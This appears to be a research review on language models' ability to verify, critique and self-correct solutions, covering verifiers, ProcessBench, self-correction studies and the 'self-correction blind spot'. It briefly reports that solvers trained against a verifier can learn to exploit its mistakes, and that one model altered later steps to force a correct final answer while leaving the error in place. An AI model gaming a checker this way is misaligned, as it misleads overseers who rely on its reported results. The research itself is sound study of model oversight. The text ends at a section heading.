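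Models soon became able to solve most of these problems without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of them unaided. GPT-3 had 175 billion, or about 10¹¹. Two years after that estimate, GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of 200 at the first attempt.

Labels based on final answers also teach a verifier to accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people judge every step instead, and trained the verifier to predict those judgements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over final-answer labels at about 8%.

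Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This again gives credit to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels come instead from Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check proofs. Some newer verifiers write out their reasons before judging a step, as *PRO-Step* (2026) explains. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a solver trained with a verifier can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes instead of reasoning better.

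### Detecting a flaw and describing it

A checker may recognize that an answer is bad without being able to say why. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to write answers, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and describe the flaw in words. Most of the answers summarized one aspect of a passage. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

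To compare the three abilities on one scale, the researchers measured how good an answer each one produced:

- For production, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For detection, the model wrote two answers and they kept the one it considered less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious one.

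If detection leads to better answers than critique does, the model can apparently recognise some bad answers without being able to explain what is wrong with them.

Critique did worse than detection on the summaries, and larger models did not close the gap. Critique also did worse on a logic puzzle, but it did better than detection on addition and reading comprehension. An addition critique only has to name a wrong digit. In 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, for example, the sixth digit from the right should be 4.

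Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may detect flaws they do not describe. They gave another possible explanation for the summaries, which is that the model may have recognised the writing style of a worker who often made mistakes and marked the summary down without finding anything wrong in it. The comparison also slightly favours critique, because a person discards the invalid criticisms.

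Critiques written by language models helped people find about 50% more flaws. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, readers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. But even naming the faulty step in a solution has remained difficult for models, as Yeadon and colleagues found in physics.

### Misjudging answers to familiar questions

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models learn to produce expert-looking work without understanding it as well as a person would. If a person and a model produce equally good work, the person should therefore be noticeably better at judging it. This does not imply that models are better at producing work than at judging it.

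"The Generative AI Paradox" compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, which included dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. On 10 of the 13, at least one model wrote acceptable answers more often than people did but picked the right answer from a list less often. Both models showed this pattern on seven. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people did well in both cases.

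The models also made mistakes about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then said that the friends had sketched only one design.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The human answers came from existing datasets and different people did the choosing, so the study does not show how well one person does both tasks. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that people could answer simple questions about their own writing. The scores for writing and choosing are not directly comparable either, because a conversation can continue in many acceptable ways but only one option on a list counts as right.

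*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing evaluation. Three models answered 905 trivia questions and marked other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and marked 80% correctly, while GPT-3.5 scored 79% and 62%. Google's PaLM 2 was better at marking (70%) than answering (66%). Most of the shortfall in marking came from judging Vicuna-13b, a weaker model that sometimes replied with a list of options instead of an answer.

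The researchers then looked only at questions the marker had answered correctly itself. They report marking accuracy of 80% to 90%, but their printed totals give between 77% and 79%. Those totals also give the hit and false alarm rates needed to calculate d′.

| Marker | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged (hit rate) | Right answers flagged (false alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 80% | 21% | 1.6 |
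| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 32% | 14% | 0.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 78% | 16% | 9% | 0.3 |

The three models were about equally accurate, but only GPT-4 was much good at telling right answers from wrong ones. PaLM 2 accepted 84% of wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. It still scored 78% because most of the answers it judged were right.

Oh and colleagues also thought it paradoxical that models accepted right answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly, as PaLM 2 did 89% of the time. But a grader that accepts nearly every answer will accept most right ones, and people also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it.

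These models often seemed to ignore their own answers when marking, whereas the newer models that Sun and colleagues studied often relied too much on theirs.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model that checks well should be able to improve its own answers by reviewing them, and several papers had reported large gains from this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of those gains to the use of an answer key. The earlier researchers had used the key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

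The answer key is a big advantage. With it, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Picking at random from the untried options, with two more tries, would correct half of the errors and reach about 88%.

Without the key, reviewing made the answers worse.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
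| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge their own reasoning, but the instructions may have caused some of the loss in accuracy. After one review, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points when the researchers asked it to report any serious problems, but by only half a point when they asked it to verify the answer and explain. On 200 questions, that is a net loss of seven correct answers compared with one, so the difference could be due to chance, or the first instruction may have made the model more willing to object.

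Solving a problem again improved accuracy more than criticism did. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

These results all concern models reviewing their own work. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the actor and rater probably share many mistakes, so the same models might do better when checking another agent's work.

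Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They used 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" partway through. For four of the puzzles, people with no special training marked the first mistake and agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, 53% of the time.

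Tyen and colleagues tested correction only on PaLM 2. They told the model which step was wrong, and it rewrote that step, with up to eight attempts to produce something different, then continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%. PaLM 2 only had to write a different step, so it did not need to understand the mistake.

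Other researchers soon challenged the pessimism about self-correction, for example in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024). *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the mistake-finding test on newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and concludes that these models are starting to be able to identify their own errors.

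### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) became a standard test of locating errors. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve models wrote to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. The checker has to name the earliest wrong step or say that every step is correct. Steps after the first error aren't scored, because people may disagree about whether a step is wrong when it follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

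One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and gets cos 28° instead of cos 152°. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, caught the mistake by trying θ = 30°, which gives about 0.87 on one side and −0.87 on the other.

The score, called F1, combines two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the exact step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, then

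F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that locates 60% of the errors and accepts 90% of the sound solutions has an F1 score of 72%. One that accepts everything scores zero, although the average of its two rates is 50%. When a solution contains an error, missing it and flagging the wrong step lower F1 equally, so F1 does not show how often a checker detects that something is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues averaged the scores over four sets of problems. The last row of the table comes from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026).

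| Checker | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic step labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B, trained to check steps | 75.8 |

Human labels worked much better than automatic ones, and reasoning models did better still, without special training as checkers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also finds that detailed step labels remain important for this test. Zhang and colleagues improved their checker by letting it read later steps. In their analysis, this cut the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because some steps that look odd at first make sense once the solver uses them.

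The highest score in their comparison is still o1-mini's from 2024. They did not test any leading model from 2026, so the table is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. Results from a different test, *CatchBench* (2026), suggest that localisation can still be hard. Models had to find the decisive mistake in records of AI agents failing at a task. GPT-5.5 found it 45% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed about half. However, these records are very different from mathematical solutions.

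ProcessBench also found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions to its hardest set of problems. Cobbe and colleagues therefore lost little accuracy by labelling solutions to school problems by their final answers, but the same method would mislabel about half of the solutions that reach the right answer on the hardest problems.

### Not knowing or not checking

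Suppose two models each miss 40 of 100 flawed solutions. Model A cannot solve those 40 problems and cannot tell that anything is wrong. Model B can solve all 100 problems but accepts 40 of the solutions without checking them closely. They get the same score, but Model A needs to learn more mathematics, while Model B needs to use what it already knows.

ProcessBench scores do not separate a model's ability to check solutions from its ability to solve the problems. Scores fall as the problems get harder, but harder problems are more difficult both to solve and to check. The high score of o1-mini could come from better solving, more careful checking or both. Even human experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which the models did not receive.

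The puzzles that Tyen and colleagues used need no special knowledge, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for GPT-4's failures to locate mistakes. Its results also depended heavily on the instructions, even though its knowledge stayed the same. In the logical deduction puzzles, it located the mistake correctly 68% of the time when it answered yes or no about each step, but only 10% of the time when it reasoned about each step first. The lower score may reflect overzealous checking rather than a failure to check. If GPT-4 wrongly objected to an early step, it got the location wrong even if it would have spotted the real mistake later.

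Oh and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations, because they knew which questions each marker had answered correctly. But a single correct answer may be a lucky guess, and GPT-4 did not mark about 8% of its own correct answers as correct. Trivia answers also have no steps to check. A better test would use flawed solutions to multi-step problems that the checker can reliably solve. Researchers began running such tests in 2025.

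## Experiments that separate checking from solving, 2025

If a checker misses a flaw only because it cannot solve the problem, showing it a correct solution should let it find the flaw. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tried this with six language models, and it helped less than one might expect. Of two other experiments from the same year, one had 15 models check each other's work, and the other kept an error fixed and changed only who seemed to have made it.

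### Giving the checker a correct solution

Srivatsa and colleagues tested models on 1,002 flawed solutions to grade-school word problems and 2,077 flawed solutions to harder problems. Each model had to name the first wrong step, at first with only the problem and the flawed solution, and then with a reference solution as well. The reference solution raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54% to 64% on the grade-school problems and from 39% to 44% on the harder ones. Picking a step at random would be right 18% of the time on the grade-school problems and 10% on the harder ones.

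The instructions to find the first mistake already revealed that every solution contained one. The reference solution could therefore help the models only if they could match its steps to the student's, which is hard when the two solutions use different methods.

Suppose two adults and three children pay £35 at a museum where an adult ticket costs twice as much as a child's. The reference solution counts each adult as two children, so £35 buys seven child tickets at £5 each, and an adult pays £10. A student instead calls the adult price x and writes 2x + 3(x/2) = 35. The student then simplifies the left side to 5x/2 instead of 7x/2 and gets £14. The reference solution shows that £14 is wrong, but it doesn't use x and has no step to compare with the student's faulty addition.

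Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model use the reference to rewrite the student's solution, changing only the incorrect parts. In the museum example, the rewritten version would keep the student's equation and continue with 7x/2 = 35. The first line the model changed is then the first mistake. The table gives the results for the harder problems.

| Model | Problems solved | Errors located, no help | With reference solution | With corrected student solution |
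|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 24% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 85% | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 87% | 22% | 29% | 21% |

The corrected version helped five of the six models more than the reference did, although LearnLM, which Google had trained for teaching, gained very little. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra writing, because in the other two conditions the models gave only a step number.

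Qwen2.5-Math was the best solver on these problems but almost the worst at locating errors. When it rewrote a student's solution, it often left the first mistake in place and changed later steps to force the right final answer. In one case it gave several contradictory values for x, although it could do the step correctly when solving the problem by itself.

Srivatsa and colleagues also tested whether each model located errors better in problems it could solve. They used φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when the outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and instructions, φ never rose above 0.134. It was 0.049 for GPT-4o on the school problems without a reference. Given GPT-4o's overall scores, this means it located about 56% of the errors in problems it had solved and 50% in problems it had not.

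But a small φ can correspond to a larger difference in percentages when a model solves most of the problems. The highest φ, 0.134, came from Qwen2.5-Math on the school problems, where it located the error in about 48% of the problems it solved and 30% of those it didn't. Two of the Llama models showed no relationship on the same problems. So solving a problem was usually a weak predictor of locating the error in it, though it had some predictive value for some models.

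The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage when checking. They solved the problems step by step in writing, but had to name the faulty step in another agent's solution without writing anything else.

How well the models located an error also depended on the kind of mistake. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to pick a step well after the real error. Such misunderstandings were the most common type of mistake in the school problems, at 29%. They can produce several steps that look fine individually, so perhaps the models flagged an error only once the numbers had become implausible.

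### Changing the problem, the solver and the checker

Zhou and colleagues gave 15 models 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all the models. Every model then judged a sample of solutions from all 15, including its own, and explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers could therefore change the problem, the solver or the checker while holding the other two roughly constant.

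Checkers raised fewer false alarms on easier problems, but how often they caught flawed solutions did not vary consistently with difficulty. The false alarms often came from checkers solving the problem themselves. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and the bags match if he picks either of the two that share a colour, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o also counted six possible outcomes and two good ones, but it gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms contained a similar mistake in its own solving.

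The solver's strength mainly affected the hit rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference does not arise simply because the stronger model failed on harder problems.

In one example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the problem is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (probability 25/36) or both pick 2 (1/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B found the contradiction and worked out 13/18. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36. Its remaining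 steps were consistent with that mistake, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted the solution.

Qwen2.5-72B could solve this problem, since it did so while checking the weaker solution. It missed the second error because it followed GPT-4o's reasoning instead of working out the answer itself. More generally, wrong solutions from stronger models contained fewer contradictions, basic arithmetic slips and missing answers, which are the easiest flaws to notice.

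Faulty answer keys may account for part of the fall in hit rates. Zhou and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers, so if the key is wrong, a correct solution counts as flawed and a checker that accepts it appears to miss an error. A strong solver makes fewer real errors, so these mislabelled solutions will form a larger share of its supposedly wrong answers. The fall from 68% to 17% seems too large for faulty keys to explain entirely, but the true fall could be smaller.

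Filtering solutions helps weaker solvers more because their mistakes are easier to detect. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. When GPT-4o discarded the solutions it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Explanations that hide errors

A strong model's errors would be less of a problem if its explanations helped readers find them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) calls this property error verifiability and tests whether it improves as models become more accurate.

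Zhu and colleagues have raters judge whether an answer is right, once without the model's explanation and once with it. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the judgement made without the explanation was right. The score is the raters' accuracy with the explanation, averaged equally over the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer is right about all the answers in two groups and none in the other two, and so scores 0.5.

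Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of mathematical and factual questions, with three other language models as raters. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. A similar effect appeared in one of the smaller models, Tulu 3.1 8B, after a stage of training that rewarded it for writing responses that people prefer. Before this stage, raters caught 72% of the wrong answers with an explanation that they had accepted without one. After it, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong explanations more fluent and so more convincing.

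Another possible reason for these results is that a more accurate model gets different questions wrong, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot however it explains them. Sorting the answers by the raters' first judgements accounts for some of this difference, but probably not all of it. The results still show that a more accurate model does not necessarily write explanations that expose its errors.

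The evidence from people is weaker. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems and were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each condition had 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance.

Adding information from other sources helped raters, but rewriting explanations in a clearer or simpler style did not reliably help. For mathematics, a model compared each explanation with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised the scores of all three models tested by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model's notes on which claims were false raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

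### When solving ability helps

Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were generally better checkers. They measured checking by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions rejected and the share of sound solutions accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. But how much solving ability helped depended on the problem's difficulty, as these approximate figures for mathematics show.

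| Average success rate on the problems | Checkers compared | How often each solves them | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 60% and 40% | 0.70 for both |
| 40–50% | Qwen3-32B and a weaker solver | 80% and 50% | 0.75 and 0.70 |
| 90–100% | Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B | Nearly 100% for both | About 0.10 apart |

On problems of medium difficulty, solving and checking improved together. On hard problems, even the best solver failed too often for its extra ability to help much with checking. On the easiest problems, both models could solve nearly everything, so the gap in checking must have come from something else. Zhou and colleagues suggest it came from the ability to notice subtle mistakes made by strong solvers.

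On hard logic questions with only a few possible answers, some checkers did worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options, and a checker always picks a wrong one and accepts only solutions that match its answer. It will reject every correct solution. When the solver is also wrong, the two will pick different options about half the time, so the checker will catch half of the wrong solutions. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.25. With ten options, a checker that is always wrong would still reject every correct solution, but it would catch eight in nine wrong ones, which raises its balanced accuracy to 0.44.

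These findings seem to contradict those of Srivatsa and colleagues because the two experiments measured different abilities. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a checker judged the whole solution, which counted as sound if its final answer was right. Solving the problem and comparing answers works very well for that task, but much less well for locating an error. Srivatsa and colleagues' models already had the information that the solution was wrong, and finding that an adult ticket costs £10 instead of £14 does not show which line of the algebra contains the error.

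Zhou and colleagues compared models with each other, while Srivatsa and colleagues calculated φ across problems within a single model, so both patterns can hold at once. In the table of results for the harder problems, the models that solved more problems also tended to locate more errors, apart from Qwen2.5-Math. The correlation is 0.90 without that model and 0.54 with it, although five or six models are too few for either figure to be precise. The school problems showed no such pattern, and GPT-4o solved the fewest of them but located the second most errors. All six models solved at least 77% of the school problems, so the lack of a pattern fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that other abilities matter more when problems are easy.

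Solving ability therefore seems to help a checker decide whether an answer is wrong, at least on problems of medium difficulty. It predicts less reliably whether the checker can find the mistake. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, is very good at solving problems but poor at finding mistakes.

### The same error from a different source

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears to be their own. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. In one condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui starts the model's reply with the wrong answer and lets the model continue. The error is worded identically in both, so a model that corrects it in the first condition must know enough to correct it in the second.

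Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected when the error is the model's own) / (share corrected when it is the user's)

If a model corrects 80% of errors when they are the user's and 20% when they are its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Zero means the source makes no difference, and a negative value means the model corrects its own errors more often. The formula doesn't measure how good the model is overall, so a model that corrects 4% of the user's errors and 1% of its own also has a blind spot of 0.75.

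Tsui tested 14 openly available non-reasoning models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made naturally. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer, including when Tsui added "Wait" after an error in the model's own reply.

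| Problems | User's error | Model's own error | Model's own error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although it gave the models no information about the error. The models evidently could have corrected many of these mistakes but did not try. However, every solution in the test was wrong, so the test could not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. "Wait" may only have lowered the models' threshold for objecting. The blind spot itself could partly reflect a higher threshold for objecting to their own work.

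Tsui's design nearly reverses that of Trouche and colleagues, who had people judge their own arguments as if someone else had written them. The models had not written the errors that Tsui presented as theirs. The two conditions also differed in position, since a model starts a new reply after a user's error but has to interrupt its own reply to correct itself. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the model's role in the conversation and does not claim that models recognise their own writing.

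The test also measures correction rather than detection. A model that notices a mistake but then makes another gets no credit, and a model that solves the problem again may reach the right answer without finding the original mistake.

### Why models leave their own errors alone

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples from which models learn to answer questions. Most show polished answers with no mistakes. In five widely used collections of such examples, at least half of the answers contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

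To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school word problems, the share of its own errors that it corrected rose from 2% to 36%. Over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than the mathematics needed for the test.

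A small part of the reduction in the blind spot comes from how it is calculated. After training, the model corrected fewer of the user's errors in school problems, 56% instead of 65%, which makes the blind spot smaller even if nothing else changes. If that rate had stayed at 65%, the blind spot would have been 0.44 instead of the 0.35 that Tsui reports. Both are far below the original 0.97, so most of the improvement was real.

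Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models. Tsui subtracted the models' average internal activity after a user's error from their average activity after an error of their own, which gave a pattern that represents the change of role. Tsui used this to shift the models' activity towards the state that follows a user's error, without changing the text. The shift raised the share of its own errors that Llama 3.1 8B corrected in school problems from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" hardly changed activity along this pattern, so it must work mostly in some other way.

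### Errors that models really made

A model may find planted errors unusually easy to recognise because it might never have made them itself. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the dataset.

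These percentages can't be compared directly with the 64.5%, because Tsui chose only errors that the models had failed to correct in their own replies. With errors chosen this way, the formula would give a blind spot of 1 if a model corrected even one of them when it was presented as the user's. The useful figure is the share of errors that a model could correct once they seemed to come from someone else. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models knew enough to catch, though some of the corrections may have been lucky second attempts.

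Still, the low numbers suggest that changing the apparent source of an error often does little to help a model correct it. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65% of the planted errors in school problems when they were presented as the user's, but only 10% of its own natural errors from ProcessBench, a set of step-by-step mathematical solutions. Some of those problems were very hard, but leaving out the two most difficult sets raised the figure only to 12%. The model may not have known how to solve the rest, or whatever misled it the first time may have misled it again, as Fleming and Daw's model predicts when the actor and rater have highly correlated evidence.

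### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu proposed a mathematical explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and its internal state changes at each step. A disturbance to that state can fade or persist over the following steps. They combine the effects of all the steps into one matrix and calculate its spectral radius, R, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If R is below 1, applying the matrix repeatedly makes any disturbance fade.

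They argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when R is at least 1, because the influence of its error then persists and makes the wrong answer seem right. A word such as "Wait" should overcome this if the size of its effect on the internal state, relative to the state itself, is greater than

(1 − R) / (1 + R)

This theory has serious problems. The blind spot is supposed to exist only when R is 1 or more, but the formula then gives a threshold of zero or less, which Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge is "vacuous". They nevertheless claim to explain the effect of "Wait" by setting R to 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they also derive that the word's effect must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it.

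The theory does not match Tsui's experiment either. It treats a user's error as text and a model's own error as a disturbance to its internal state, but Tsui inserted both as text. The reported results are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models before any treatment, but the individual rates they list for those models average about 36%. Tsui's explanation based on training examples has much better support, because changing the examples changed the behaviour.

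### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. The closed models that Tsui tested also had blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but only 42.7% of its own.

Reasoning models did much better, with blind spots that were small and sometimes negative. Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, corrected 4.5% of its own errors without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 79.3%.

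Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as checkers in their long-reasoning modes, and both still caught fewer errors when the solver was stronger. Unlike the other checkers, they caught more errors on easier problems, so they may make better use of their problem-solving ability when checking answers.

Srivatsa and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and none of the three experiments included a leading model from late 2026.

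## Checking when the final answer gives no help, 2026

In many earlier experiments, a checker could do well by solving the problem and comparing answers. Sun and colleagues gave models solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so comparing answers would not expose the flaw. They compared how well the models judged these solutions with how well the same models solved the original problems. The nine reasoning models they tested include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, both from 2026. Other researchers have tested models on proofs and research proposals, which have no short answer to compare.

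### Four ways to spoil a solution

Sun and colleagues made 1,001 flawed solutions by altering sound solutions to school and competition problems in four ways. One problem in their grading instructions concerns a class of 24 students. Half are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are doing homework. The sound solution calculates 24/2 = 12, 24/3 = 8, 12 + 8 = 20 and 24 − 20 = 4. The table shows how each kind of flaw could look in this problem.

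| Flaw | What the researchers changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | They removed a fact from the question | The question asks only how many students are doing homework, but the solution still starts from 24 |
| Shuffled steps | They put the steps in random order | The solution begins with 24 − 20 = 4, before the 20 has been worked out |
| Missing step | They deleted an essential step | The solution goes from 24/2 = 12 straight to 12 + 8 = 20 |
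| Circular reasoning | They had a language model write an argument that only asserts the answer | "Four students are doing homework, because four is the number that completes the class" |

In the shuffled and shortened solutions, every line may be true, and the flaw is in the order of the lines or in what is left out. The results may therefore not apply to solutions that contain a false step, such as when the pupil relies on a false rule to cancel the sixes in 16/64.

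There were also two sets of 861 control solutions, one sound and the other with both flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Any grade below the full 3 counted as detecting a flaw, so picking grades from 0 to 3 at random would detect 75% of the flaws but accept only 25% of the sound solutions.

| | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Flaws detected, wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
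| Flaws detected, right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |
| Sound solutions accepted | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |

The models caught nearly every flawed solution with a wrong answer but missed many with a right one. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, detected only 25.2% of the flaws in solutions with right answers. GPT-5 detected 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Most of the models easily detected circular reasoning, many had trouble detecting shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

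A language model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so the checkers might have recognised its style instead of finding the errors. Sun and colleagues tested this with 240 new wrong solutions that imitated the style of the originals. Five models still caught between 89% and 99.6% of them.

The people were American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same instructions as the models. They spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading a flawed solution with a right answer than when solving a problem.

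### Evidence that models confirm the answer

Sun and colleagues attribute the models' failures partly to answer confirmation bias. When a model can easily find the right answer itself and the solution contains that answer, the model accepts the reasoning too readily. They looked for this bias in what the models wrote while grading and in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

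In one problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show over five days. The shuffled solution begins by adding 22 and 11 hours, before explaining where either number comes from. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value, found that they all matched, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks. In another, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the correct distance between the stops, 25 miles. DeepSeek R1 pointed out that the solution never used the 15 miles, but attributed the missing subtraction to the pupil's mental arithmetic and also gave full marks. Such allowances largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong.

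Some of these judgements are easier to defend than Sun and colleagues suggest. In one of their examples of circular reasoning, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution is full of invented jargon, such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also shows that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks on that basis. Sun and colleagues treat this as an invented justification, but substituting an answer into the problem's conditions is a legitimate way to check it.

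The evidence that models solve the problem first instead of tracing the steps is also weaker than it looks. It comes from a language model that labelled the graders' reasoning. In the 100 cases that people labelled too, the people found independent solving in 38 and the labelling model found it in 47. The labelling model's instructions described independent solving as glossing over the pupil's steps, so the definition included part of what Sun and colleagues wanted to show.

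### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

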